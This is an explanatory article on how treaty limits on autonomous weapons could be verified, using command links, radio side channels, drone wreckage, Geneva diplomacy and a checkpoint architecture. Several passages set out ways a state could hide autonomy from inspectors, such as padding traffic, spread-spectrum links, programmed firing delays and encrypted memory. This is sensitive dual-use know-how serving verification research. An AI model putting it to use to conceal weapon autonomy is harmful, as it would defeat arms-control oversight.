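# Verifying arms control limits on autonomous military systems through their communications

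## Autonomous weapons, the limits proposed for them, and their communications

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A remotely operated weapon is also uncrewed, but a human chooses each target and orders each attack over a communications link. Armed drones, uncrewed boats and ground robots can belong to either class, and a software change can move the same machine from one to the other. States have debated limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, under a United Nations treaty on conventional arms, but have not yet agreed on binding rules.

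Any limit raises the problem of verification, which in arms control means gathering and judging information to decide whether a state is keeping a treaty. (Engineers also use the word for testing software for errors.) Inspectors could verify compliance with some rules by looking at the machines. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) observed that a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be straightforward to verify on site, since most such vehicles have no room for a crew. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and scholars that wants autonomous weapons banned.

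Inspectors would have no such visible marker under a treaty that forbids autonomous weapons but permits remotely operated ones, which is why communications are of interest. A remotely operated weapon depends on a command link, which carries orders from a human operator's console to the weapon. An autonomous weapon can attack without one. If inspectors could learn what passed over that link, or what the weapon recorded, they might establish whether a person ordered an attack.

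### Human control, "in the loop" and "on the loop"

Soldiers and engineers describe an attack as a loop of steps: find an object, identify it, choose it as a target, fire, and look at the result. A human is "in the loop" when the weapon cannot fire until that person approves the particular attack. A human is "on the loop" when the weapon fires by itself while the person watches and can stop it. Such a weapon counts as autonomous because the attack goes ahead if the person does nothing. Some weapons have no human in either position, and the last human decision can be the launch. An old example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives onto enemy radars that it detects.

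Official definitions are less precise. The United States treats a weapon as semi-autonomous, or "human in the loop", if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Defense Primer* (2023). This class includes fire-and-forget missiles, which guide themselves to a target that a human has identified. The US directive on autonomy in weapons defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026) notes in a study of target selection, but it is vaguer about what that person must do. Gubrud and Altmann complained that the version of the directive then in force didn't specify whether an operator has to place a cursor on the target's image or can just say "Go" when only one group of targets is in view.

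A Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva adopted its own working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system on 4 September 2026. The definition, which the legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), covers a combination of weapons and technological components that is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, the chair said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, and that a state's purpose in designing the system does not matter. He also said that a specific group of targets is a particular formation that the personnel have picked out themselves. If they instead give the weapon a class of objects and leave it to find the members, the weapon stays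 within the definition.

Messages and logs show how a weapon behaved, but not what it could have done with another setting. This matters to inspectors because the Geneva definition emphasizes capability. A drone with an unused autonomous mode in its software would meet that definition, but if it had fired only on human orders, its communications would match those of a remotely operated weapon. Inspectors would therefore need some way to examine software to verify a treaty that limits capability, but could rely on evidence about attacks for one that limits use.

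Sari sees a further difficulty in the adopted wording, which requires only that components operate together, whereas earlier drafts referred to components "functionally integrated" with the weapon. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the nodes that spot a target, validate it and fire may differ from one attack to the next, so it is not always possible to say in advance which components make up the weapon system. An inspector who watched only the link between one console and one drone could miss the computer that chose the target.

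### One machine, one setting

Software can already perform most steps of a remotely operated attack. It detects, tracks, labels and ranks objects in the video, and steers the weapon once the operator approves. Gubrud and Altmann concluded that converting such a weapon to full autonomy could be as simple as throwing a software switch. An armed vehicle that already has good sensors and a general-purpose computer might need only a new program.

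In a simplified case, a drone's program waits for an approval message for target 14 and then releases the weapon. If the owner changes a setting called "approval required" from yes to no, the program releases the weapon as soon as target 14 reaches the top of the program's own target ranking. The airframe, camera, radio and warhead stay the same, and the owner can change the setting back before an inspector arrives.

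Gubrud and Altmann considered it virtually impossible to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and expected states to reject the attempt as far too intrusive. They did see one obstacle to cheating: a militarily potent autonomous weapon needs extensive development and testing under full autonomous control, and large test programmes are hard to conceal. This is probably less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a developer can let the software make choices without acting on them while human operators fly ordinary missions, then compare its choices with theirs. Such trials involve no attack without a human order.

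### The data of one attack

In a hypothetical but typical case, an operator at a console 50 kilometres away flies a drone in search of an enemy rocket launcher. The drone sends compressed video from its camera to the console in a steady stream of perhaps five million bits per second. Software on the drone or at the console finds a shape that resembles a launcher and raises a target cue, which consists of a box around the object, a label, a position and a confidence score. The operator looks at the image, moves the cursor onto the box and confirms it, and the console sends this selection to the drone as a short message. A second action, such as lifting a guard and pressing a trigger, produces the fire command. The drone checks that the command comes from its own console, returns an acknowledgement and releases the weapon.

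Throughout the flight, the drone also sends telemetry, which is measurements of its own state and actions, including its position, height, fuel and whether its weapon is armed. It also exchanges messages with other drones. For instance, it may report that it has claimed target 14 so that a second drone does not attack the same launcher. This is machine-to-machine traffic, which no person writes or reads. The table shows what happens to each kind of data when the machine decides alone.

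| Data | Normal route | When the machine decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor video | Drone to console | Optional; continues if somebody supervises |
| Target cue | Drone to console, or within either | Continues inside the drone and need not leave it |
| Operator's selection | Console to drone | Disappears |
| Fire command | Console to drone | Disappears from the link; the drone's computer sends the order to the release mechanism itself |
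| Acknowledgement | Drone to console | Disappears, or shrinks to a report that the weapon has fired |
| Telemetry | Drone to console | Continues, or stays in the drone's memory |
| Messages to other drones | Drone to drone | Continue, and may carry the division of targets |

The messages that distinguish remote operation from autonomous operation are tiny. The target selection and fire command together might take a few hundred bytes, while an hour of video at five million bits per second takes more than two gigabytes. Autonomous operation most closely resembles remote operation when a human is on the loop, because video and telemetry flow as usual and the console may send occasional messages, including an order to stop.

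A fire command does not prove that a human sent it, either. A program at the console can send a selection and a fire command with nobody at the controls, and the traffic looks just like a human operator's. Gubrud and Altmann conceded that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They proposed gathering evidence around the command: the video that the operator saw, a second video of the operator's hands on the controls, and identity codes held in physical keys that the operator and the commander must keep with them.

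### Encryption, hashes and signatures

Encryption turns a message into text that only the holders of a secret key can read. In a toy version, the key is the number 3, and the sender moves each letter three places along the alphabet, so that FIRE becomes ILUH. The receiver moves each letter back. An eavesdropper can break this by trying all 25 possible shifts, but a modern cipher has too many possible keys for anyone to try them all. Encryption hides a message's content, but somebody who records the signal can still learn when the message went out and roughly how long it was, unless the sender adds filler. An inspectorate, the international body that would carry out verification under a treaty, could not read an encrypted fire command without the key. A state that handed over the key would let the inspectorate, and anyone who stole the key from it, read live orders.

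A hash is a short code computed from data that changes if the data change and does not reveal them. A toy hash of the time of an attack, 14:02, could multiply the first digit by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and the fourth by 4, and add the results: 1 + 8 + 0 + 8 = 17. If someone later alters the record to 14:03, the sum becomes 21, which exposes the change. A careful forger could defeat this toy hash, because 01:13 also gives 17. Designers of real hash functions aim to make it infeasible to find any second record with the same code. Even then, anyone who holds the hash of a bare time can recover the time by computing the code for each of the day's 1,440 minutes and seeing which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the data before computing the hash. With a hash, a state could lodge the code with an inspectorate and keep the data, which is the principle of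 the sealed engagement record.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key approved a particular message. The signer has two related keys, a private one for signing and a public one that anybody can use for checking. In a toy version of the RSA method, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 33. To sign a message whose hash is 4, the console computes 4 to the power 7, which is 16,384, and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The drone raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and accepts the message because the remainder, 4, matches the hash. If an enemy had altered the message so that its hash was 5, the check would have failed. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, which prevents outsiders from working out the private key from the public one. A valid signature ties a command to a key, and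 through the key to a console or a token, but it cannot show whether a person or a script started the signing.

### Proposed limits and the traces they would leave

The strictest widely discussed rule requires a human decision for each attack. Gubrud and Altmann would oblige states to ensure that an accountable human selects the target and decides to engage it every time a robotic weapon uses force. Compliance would appear in communications as a selection and a fire command sent from an identified console before the weapon fires. Signatures and reliable clocks could give an inspector good evidence of where these messages came from and in what order, but much less evidence of the quality of the decision. Gubrud and Altmann also want the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on machine recognition, but an operator who approves forty cues in a row without looking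 sends the same messages as one who studies each image. An approval half a second after the cue can raise suspicion because it leaves little time for thought, but a console could insert a delay.

Another proposal, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), would ban autonomous weapons that states design or use to target humans directly. It would restrict the rest to military objectives by nature, meaning objects such as tanks that are military in themselves, unlike a house that soldiers occupy. Command traffic is poor evidence of compliance with this rule, because an order to attack a person and an order to attack a truck may differ only in a label that the state's own software assigns. Sensor images from just before the attack, or the list of object classes that the software accepts as targets, would be better evidence, but states guard both closely.

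Limits on area, duration and number of attacks leave more measurable traces. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Geneva expert group's draft of December 2025, lists target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements among the things states should restrict. It adds that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. If a rule allowed autonomous attacks only within five kilometres of a declared point and within 30 minutes of activation, the mission settings loaded before take-off would contain both figures. A log of the time and position of each weapon release would then show whether the drone kept to them, provided that nobody has falsified the log and the navigation data are correct. US policy already contains a rule of this type. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), a system that cannot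 keep to its geographic area and other constraints must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. A log can preserve the request for input.

An inspector with access to machine-to-machine traffic could check a cap on the size of a swarm, or on the number of weapons under one operator, by counting addresses. Each drone needs an address to receive messages meant for it. Drones that listen without transmitting would be hard to count from outside, and two groups that coordinate through a relay might look like separate swarms. Gubrud and Altmann's proposal to register every remotely operated weapon with the inspectorate would help, because the inspectorate could compare the addresses with a list of known machines.

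Most proposals also need an exemption for close-in defence, the guns and interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles and shells when no human could react in time. Gubrud and Altmann would limit the exemption to human-supervised systems that defend vehicles or places with people in them, and would never let it cover attacks on people. Where a human has time to decide, the system would have to wait until the danger required an automatic response. Evidence of compliance with this rule would come mostly from sensor records. If a radar detects a missile six kilometres away flying at 300 metres per second, the crew has 20 seconds, and a record of range, speed and firing time would show how much of that time they had before the system fired. An adversary could also learn from the same record how far away the radar detects a missile.

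Monitoring communications is a poor way to verify a ban on possessing weapons. Gubrud and Altmann's convention would forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile weapons capable of autonomous attack, but a stored weapon transmits nothing. The December 2025 draft calls for weapons that users can deactivate in time or that disable themselves, which is easier to demonstrate. An inspector could watch a trial in which the operator sends a stop order and the weapon complies, though the trial would cover only the software running that day.

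### Where diplomacy stands

States discuss these limits mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Before the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, Elmer Schialer of Peru, the incoming chair of the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed a mandate to negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on these weapons.

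The conference did not open treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that on the last night of bargaining Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. on 21 November, states had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, a legal news service, the expert group has 2027 and 2028 for the work, and states will decide only at the end whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

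The United States favoured voluntary norms at the conference, while Russia held that humanitarian law already governs the technology. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records positions at the September preparatory meeting. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of human control, China asked for a mandate acceptable to all, and Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced late deletions from the expert report.

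President Trump and President Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America (2026).

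Verification has had little place in the Geneva work. The December 2025 draft has no clause on it. States would investigate and report incidents through their own "effective internal mechanisms", and could choose to exchange practices on the legal review of weapons. When the chair presented the adopted report in September 2026, he listed a definition, the application of humanitarian law, human control, risk reduction and accountability, but no way for one state to check another's compliance. Turkey stated for the record its understanding that the report does not require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Such sharing is unwelcome partly because of the transparency-security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance can also help an enemy attack.

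An instrument without verification would have precedents in the same convention. Gubrud and Altmann point out that its ban on blinding lasers has no compliance measures, yet states regularly respect it. They expected autonomous weapons to be harder, because a state could violate the limits by changing software and might gain a military advantage.

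## What outsiders can learn from radio signals, behaviour and wreckage

States can gather some evidence about one another's weapons without consent. The missile treaties relied heavily on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, listening posts and other sensors. Similar equipment can pick up a drone's radio link. Troops under attack can also time a drone's reactions, count the drones around it and collect the wreckage.

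### What encrypted links give away

A nearby receiver can measure the time, length, direction of travel and signal strength of each encrypted packet. The type of link is also usually easy to recognise. Most consumer and commercial drones stay in constant radio contact with their operators (Shulman, 2026, *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*). Their control link hops between narrow channels, while the video fills one broad band. In an example from *LEMMO* (2026), a study of language models that interpret raw radio samples, about 45 milliseconds of such traffic contains four control bursts of about 2.2 milliseconds each and a video signal with roughly eight times the bandwidth.

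Sciancalepore, Ibrahim and colleagues (2019), in *PiNcH*, tested how much packet sizes and timing reveal. They used an ordinary laptop to log the Wi-Fi packets between a 3DR Solo, a hobby drone, and its controller. They recorded each packet's size and the gap before the next one, then computed the average and spread of both over a sliding window. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, used these figures to classify the traffic. With windows of 200 packets from the drone, which take about 0.7 seconds to collect, it distinguished a moving drone from one on the ground about 93% of the time. It was even better at picking out the drone's traffic from recordings of a library, a cafeteria, a conference and other busy places, missing fewer than two windows in a thousand. With about 1.5 seconds of traffic, it identified which of seven stick movements the pilot was making with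 more than 95% accuracy.

These figures are probably too favourable. For the "flights", the team removed the propellers and worked the control sticks, so they recorded commands and replies but no actual flying. They also divided windows from the same recordings at random between training and testing. Shulman shows that this practice can mislead, because every recording has its own background noise and a program can learn to recognise the recording instead of the drone. He tried to tell two drone models apart in a public dataset with four recordings of each. When he tested the program on recordings not used in training, its score fell from 0.74 to 0.46, no better than guessing. In one more demanding test, Sciancalepore and colleagues trained their program on traffic recorded 20 centimetres away and still detected the drone at least 97% of the time at distances up to 200 metres, where the laptop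 missed about three quarters of the packets.

Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2018), in *Game of Drones*, went further and inferred what a drone was filming. Their method exploits video compression, in which an encoder sends a complete picture only occasionally and otherwise sends the differences between neighbouring pictures. A changing scene therefore needs more data than a still one, and encryption does not hide the amount of data. In the laboratory, they pointed a DJI Mavic at a screen and made a rectangle flicker on it. Traffic rose by 42% when the rectangle covered a tenth of the picture and by 167% when it covered all of it, while changes below 2.5% could not be distinguished from noise.

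The researchers then covered the window of a house with a film that switches between clear and white, and flickered it in a preset pattern while an operator filmed the house from a neighbour's property. The amount of encrypted video data rose and fell in the same pattern. To measure false alarms, they filmed the house without the flicker, and also the house next door. A ten-second pattern appeared by chance about 3% of the time, and a 32-second pattern never appeared. A shirt with flashing lights worked similarly when the target was a person.

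With this method, a defender could show that a drone was streaming pictures of a particular building shortly before attacking it. This would be useful evidence, but it would not show that anybody was watching the stream or that a person chose the building as a target. The defender also needs to have a flickering object in view beforehand. Nassi and colleagues note that an operator can evade the method by steering with one camera and filming with another that only stores its footage. According to the survey *SoK - Security and Privacy in the Age of Drones* (2019), the method works only on Wi-Fi drones and fails if the drone does not compress its video.

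Other researchers have found similar leaks. *Machine Learning-Based Delay-Aware UAV Detection and Operation Mode Identification* (2019) identified a drone's operating mode from packet sizes and timing alone. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of robot security, eavesdroppers can use encrypted traffic to recognise industrial robots' movements and reconstruct their workflows.

### Why military links are harder

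The experiments on drones depended on features a military designer can remove. Wi-Fi equipment labels each packet with its sender, receiver and length in a form anyone can read, but a military radio need not. Consumer drones also use well-known frequencies. *A Multi-Scenario UAV RF Dataset with Real-World Acquisition and Signal Processing Benchmarking* (2026) compares public datasets, including its own recordings of 26 drones, and all of them come from the 2.4 and 5.8 gigahertz bands. A military radio can hop across a much wider range of frequencies in a secret order, send short bursts, or aim a narrow beam at a satellite so little of the signal reaches receivers on the ground.

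It can also spread a weak signal over a wide band. If a command stream that needs about 10,000 hertz goes out over 10 million hertz, the power in any narrow slice of the band falls to about a thousandth, which may put it below the background noise. The drone holds the secret code that controls the spreading and can reassemble the signal, but to an eavesdropper without the code, the signal looks like noise. A state with sensitive receivers may still detect such a link, but it would probably be reluctant to show other states the recording, because that would reveal how good its receivers are.

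Filler traffic is another defence, and it works best for the messages that matter most to an inspector. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) argues that such leaks are an inevitable by-product of designing for efficiency. The argument is strong for video, since padding a stream of several million bits per second up to a constant rate wastes a lot of capacity. It is weaker for commands, which need far less capacity. The controller in the Sciancalepore experiment sent the drone about 55 packets a second, most of them 156 bytes long, or roughly 70,000 bits per second. A military console could send packets of one fixed size at a fixed rate and put a target selection and a fire command into two or three of them, so an outside observer could not tell from the traffic when the operator ordered the attack.

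### A silent link

Sciancalepore and colleagues state that their method cannot detect an autonomous drone, because such a drone exchanges no traffic with a controller. Silence alone does not prove that a drone is autonomous, but Ukrainian investigators used it as part of their evidence after a Russian Molniya, a winged attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, lists their reasons for concluding that the drone was autonomous. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The Molniya drones they examined had cameras but no antennas for an operator's link, and contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The module in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, and the experts found terrain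 images in it and code showing which kinds of target the software had been trained to recognise.

Operators had apparently sent the drone to that petrol station and left the software to find a propane tank there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The drone failed to get around a building and exploded beside it. The drone would probably count as autonomous under the Geneva definition, because the operators left the software to pick the individual tank.

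The code was much stronger evidence than anything else the investigators found. A Jetson module can run many kinds of programs, and Nvidia told The New York Times that it cannot trace each module after sale. Terrain images may serve only for navigation. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles already compared camera images with stored pictures of the ground in the 1980s. Radio silence and a missing antenna are even weaker evidence, because operators now routinely control drones without radio.

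A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, through which the operator sends commands and receives video. Dekoder's *Glasfaser-Drohne* (2026) explains that radio jamming has no effect on such a drone, though the spool limits its range and payload. Fibre-optic models make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). In July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser, reported that Russia was testing a fibre-optic counterpart to the Molniya with a planned range of 50 kilometres. He said that its main purpose, as with AI drones, was to hide attacks from Ukrainian radio reconnaissance (InternetUA, *Ворог випробовує новий дрон-"невидимку" на оптоволокні*, 2026). By November Russian forces were using fibre-optic Molniyas in several areas of the front, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic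 Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). If a Ukrainian listening post detects no radio signals from a Molniya, a person may therefore be controlling it throughout its flight, or nobody may be controlling it after launch.

Radio silence is weak evidence of autonomy in these conditions. Suppose that a force sends out 1,000 drones, of which 700 use fibre, 290 use radio and 10 are autonomous. An observer who labels every silent drone as autonomous will be right about 10 of 710 drones, or fewer than 2%.

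Jamming also makes radio silence hard to interpret, because the link may have carried a human decision before it was lost. Meduza reports that armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, when the software locks onto a target that an operator has already chosen. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN report that Russian drones and missiles can keep guiding themselves after losing contact with the operator. If a drone flying at 30 metres per second loses its link 600 metres from the target, it flies for its last 20 seconds in silence. An outside observer can record that silence but cannot tell whether an encrypted message just before it contained a target selection.

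Some drones never need a link because they fly a pre-programmed route to fixed coordinates and explode there, at a target planners chose before launch. The table lists evidence that could distinguish these cases.

| Reason for silence | Who chose the target | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic control | Usually the operator, during the flight | Spool and optical connector in the wreck; cable on the ground |
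| Link jammed or lost near the target | Perhaps the operator, before the loss | Radio receiver in the wreck; a log with the time of the selection |
| Pre-programmed route | Planners, before launch | Stored coordinates; no target-recognition software |
| Autonomous attack | Software, during the flight | Target classes in the code; a log of the software's choice |

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the drone itself rather than from its signals. The categories can overlap, since a fibre-optic drone may carry a computer that can take over if the cable breaks.

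### A live link without a human decision

Radio traffic is equally poor evidence that a person is in control. Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues (2026), in *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection*, found that a live signal does not prove that a drone is present. They placed three consumer drones a couple of metres from their receivers and trained a detector to distinguish a controller linked to its aircraft from background radio. It correctly identified 59 of 60 scans of linked drones and all 20 background scans. When the team switched on the controllers but left the aircraft off, the detector still reported a linked drone in 30 of 60 scans.

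They retrained the detector with such scans included and applied a stricter rule. Across all three drones, false reports fell from 35% to 5%, but the share of real links it confirmed also fell, from 90% to 40%. It did much better on two of the drones than on the third, a Phantom, whose controller used the same part of the band whether or not the aircraft was on.

Sciancalepore and colleagues recorded a similar result. In about ten minutes, their controller sent the drone 32,706 packets while it was on the ground and 32,868 while the pilot moved the control sticks. A controller sends its current state many times a second even when nobody is touching it, so an observer can tell almost nothing from the amount of traffic about what the operator is doing.

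A computer can also produce the traffic. In the autonomous flights in *Race Against the Machine* (2023), a drone-racing dataset, a tracking system sent the drone's position to the control program over Wi-Fi 275 times a second, with no pilot involved. Flights by a human pilot varied more, which suggests that an observer might look for human irregularity in the timing of commands. Sciancalepore and colleagues mention earlier research that identified individual pilots from their control signals with about 90% accuracy, but those researchers could read the commands and had recordings of each pilot. An outsider monitoring an encrypted military link would have neither advantage. A state could also replay a real pilot's stick movements. Even when a human is at the controls, they may only be steering while the software chooses the target.

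Operators can exercise little judgement even when they approve each attack. A soldier quoted in Мартищенко (2026), *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, for Radio Svoboda says that the AI marks a target with a square from a kilometre away, when the operator may not even see it. The link may therefore carry video and a genuine approval even though the operator relied almost entirely on the machine.

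### Speed and numbers

Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, argues that verification should concentrate on whether a state has used autonomous weapons in combat, since anybody with basic programming skills can build a simple one. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), he proposes judging this afterwards from how fast the weapons reacted, how many attacked together and what their wreckage contains. He starts from a case that is still disputed. A United Nations report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The president of Turkey's defence industries denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology.

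A very fast reaction is a reason to suspect that a drone is attacking autonomously, because an operator needs time to receive the video, recognise the target, decide and send a command back. If a vehicle comes out from behind a wall and a circling drone turns to attack it 0.2 seconds later, a person hardly had time to do all this. But an observer must know when the vehicle first became visible to the drone, which may have been following it through another drone's camera. The operator may also have ordered the attack before the vehicle went behind the wall. A slow reaction is not good evidence of human control, because a state that wants to hide autonomy can programme a delay of three seconds, although this makes the drone somewhat less effective.

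The number of drones can also suggest autonomy. When hundreds attack together, Kallenborn thinks it unlikely that each has its own operator or that humans could coordinate so many at once. He concedes that drones following pre-programmed GPS routes can look much the same, and suggests looking for drones that change their behaviour in response to events. If a defender shoots down one drone and another immediately takes over its target, the drones are not just following fixed routes. But they may be dividing up a human-approved list of targets, which an observer cannot see.

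The link between numbers and autonomy is also getting weaker. *HADRON* (2024), a paper on the control of military drones, notes that automated flight lets one expert user control several drones. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) offers a better indicator, the number of sub-swarms acting independently. A handful of operators could direct 200 drones attacking in four groups by choosing a target for each group. If the same drones split into 80 groups that all manoeuvre separately, the attacker needs far more people, though a large army might have them. Altmann treats an attack that would have needed an unrealistic number of operators, like a suspiciously fast reaction, as grounds for an inspectorate to request the records of the attack. That seems about right, because neither observation can establish whether the drones acted autonomously. The Zaporizhzhia drones would not have stood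 out on this measure, since six operators could easily have flown a group of six.

### Wreckage

Armies lose so many drones that investigators have plenty to examine. Recovered drones may contain flight logs, images and video, and specialists can trace their components. The amount of data depends on the type of drone. A simple radio-controlled aircraft turns the pilot's signals into motor speeds and offers no useful digital evidence, according to *Who Watches the New Watchmen?* (2021), a paper on drone forensics. A drone with an autopilot has much more to examine, including a flight controller and a GPS receiver.

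Kallenborn proposes two physical tests. If a drone seems unable to receive remote input, he regards this as strong evidence that it operated autonomously. A drone with no receiver has certainly flown without an operator, but it may have been heading for fixed coordinates. If a drone has no chip specially designed for AI, he regards this as strong evidence that it lacks autonomous capabilities. But some autonomous weapons do not need AI chips. The Harpy, which dives onto enemy radars, can find them by their transmissions, without having to recognise them in images. Kallenborn thinks the presence of an AI chip proves little, because the software may only help guide the drone towards a target that a human chose.

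The owner can also prevent investigators from examining the wreckage. Kallenborn warns that sophisticated military drones may have a self-destruct function or encrypted memory, and that investigators lack the reference copies of hardware and software that exist for popular commercial models. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that some of the drones failed to explode and that the computer's data were unencrypted. Encrypting the memory would be easy, so other states are unlikely to be as lucky once such evidence starts to have consequences.

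The side that was attacked normally recovers the wreck, and it has both the opportunity and a motive to alter the data. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters two wrecked drones with Nvidia modules inside, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Nvidia identified the hardware from photographs, which could not show what software it had been running. An inspectorate would want to make its own copy of the memory soon after the attack, or at least have a reliable record of everyone who had handled the drone.

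### Rebuilding source code with AI

Even if investigators can read the memory, they still have to work out what the program does. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into machine code for the processor, removing all comments and most names. A setting that the source code calls "approval required" may survive only as a single byte, and an analyst has to trace how the rest of the program uses that byte to find out what it does. Decompilation, which turns machine code back into readable source code, used to take experts a lot of time.

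AI agents changed this in 2026, at least for video games. According to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (October 2026), hobbyists were by then using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, which used to take volunteer teams years. Games suit AI agents because a program can automatically check each attempt against the original, so an agent can try thousands of versions of a piece of code and keep the one that matches.

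The same methods should also make captured drones easier to analyse. The automatic check works the same way whatever the program does, and a drone's software for handling targets may well be smaller than a modern game. An agent could look for the code that operates the warhead and trace backwards to see whether any path reaches it without a message from the console. If this works, a small state or an inspectorate with a modest budget could do work that has so far required a well-staffed intelligence agency. The methods are less certain to help if the drone uses an unusual processor or if a damaged memory chip is missing part of the program.

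AI does not help much with properly encrypted memory, because there is no machine code to analyse until somebody obtains the key. The part that recognises targets is probably a neural network, a large table of numbers that a computer adjusted during training, so it would have no source code to recover. Investigators could instead run the network on test images and record which objects it accepts as targets.

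A rebuilt program would be good evidence of what a system can do, which the Geneva definition emphasizes, but less conclusive under a rule about how it is used. If the code contains one mode that waits for an operator's approval and another that does not, investigators still need a log of the final flight to tell which was running.

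## Inspecting the commands that reach the weapon

A cooperating owner can show inspectors the commands inside the weapon, after its computer has decrypted them. The inspectors then don't need a captured wreck or the key to the radio link, but they may see far more than the commands. Many experts, including Gubrud, have argued that inspectors would have to read all of a weapon's software, since any unread part could hide a program that fires the weapon. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed a design that would let them read much less.

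### Closed zones, open zones and the checkpoint

A drone's subsystems for navigation, communications, sensors, targeting and weapon release often run separate programs, which an operating system coordinates. A treaty that reserves the use of force for humans concerns only a few of these subsystems, so Mittelsteadt divides the drone into two kinds of zone.

Inspectors never look inside a closed zone, which Mittelsteadt calls a quarantine zone. They always assume it contains AI, and the owner can put anything secret there, including the operating system. An open zone, or verification zone, contains a function that the treaty reserves for humans, such as weapon release. The owner knows in advance that inspectors will see this zone's hardware and code, so it can build the zone without secret technology.

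The inspectors then have to find out where the open zone gets its instructions. If nothing connects it to a closed zone, AI there cannot control it. But a weapon has to receive orders from somewhere, so Mittelsteadt adds a checkpoint, a small component that every command to fire must pass through. The checkpoint authenticates the sender of each instruction and blocks any that the sender isn't permitted to give. The strictest version accepts instructions only from a human source. A "centaur" checkpoint lets a navigation AI supply target coordinates but not give the order to fire. The checkpoint's program could be short enough for an inspector to read and understand in full.

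In Mittelsteadt's example, an inspector wants to verify that a military drone cannot use force without a human in the loop. The states have agreed to open the weapon-release subsystem to inspection and to keep others, such as fuel management, closed. The inspector examines the release subsystem for AI, then traces each of its inputs to the source. If an input comes from a closed zone, AI could be sending it, and the inspector cannot confirm compliance. If every input comes from open zones without AI, the inspector can confirm that AI does not control the use of force.

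The example leaves out the radio. A human's order reaches a real drone through a receiver, a decryption unit and probably the operating system, and most owners would want to keep all three closed to inspectors. Under Mittelsteadt's rule, an inspector would therefore have to fail nearly every remotely operated drone. Digital signatures could solve this. If the console signs each order with a private key that never leaves the console, the closed parts of the drone can relay or lose an order, but they cannot forge one that the checkpoint would accept.

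Signatures would also help with a weakness in the centaur version. After an operator approves an attack on a truck, software in the closed zone could send the missile the coordinates of a house. The software would then determine the target, even though a human ordered the strike. To prevent this, the console could include the coordinates in the signed order, and the checkpoint could load them directly into the missile.

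### Weaknesses of the design

Mittelsteadt acknowledges that the subsystems of existing weapons are highly interconnected, and that engineers may be unable to separate some of them. A single component that handles every instruction may also slow the weapon down. He therefore expects states to introduce checkpoints gradually, as they design new weapons. He also acknowledges that states may refuse to take part if they distrust the technical decisions or see too little benefit.

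Openness also creates a cyber risk, because anyone who studies the open zone can look for flaws in it. The risk would be greater if all parties to a treaty used one standard checkpoint, because a single flaw could then let an enemy block the fire commands of every weapon with that checkpoint.

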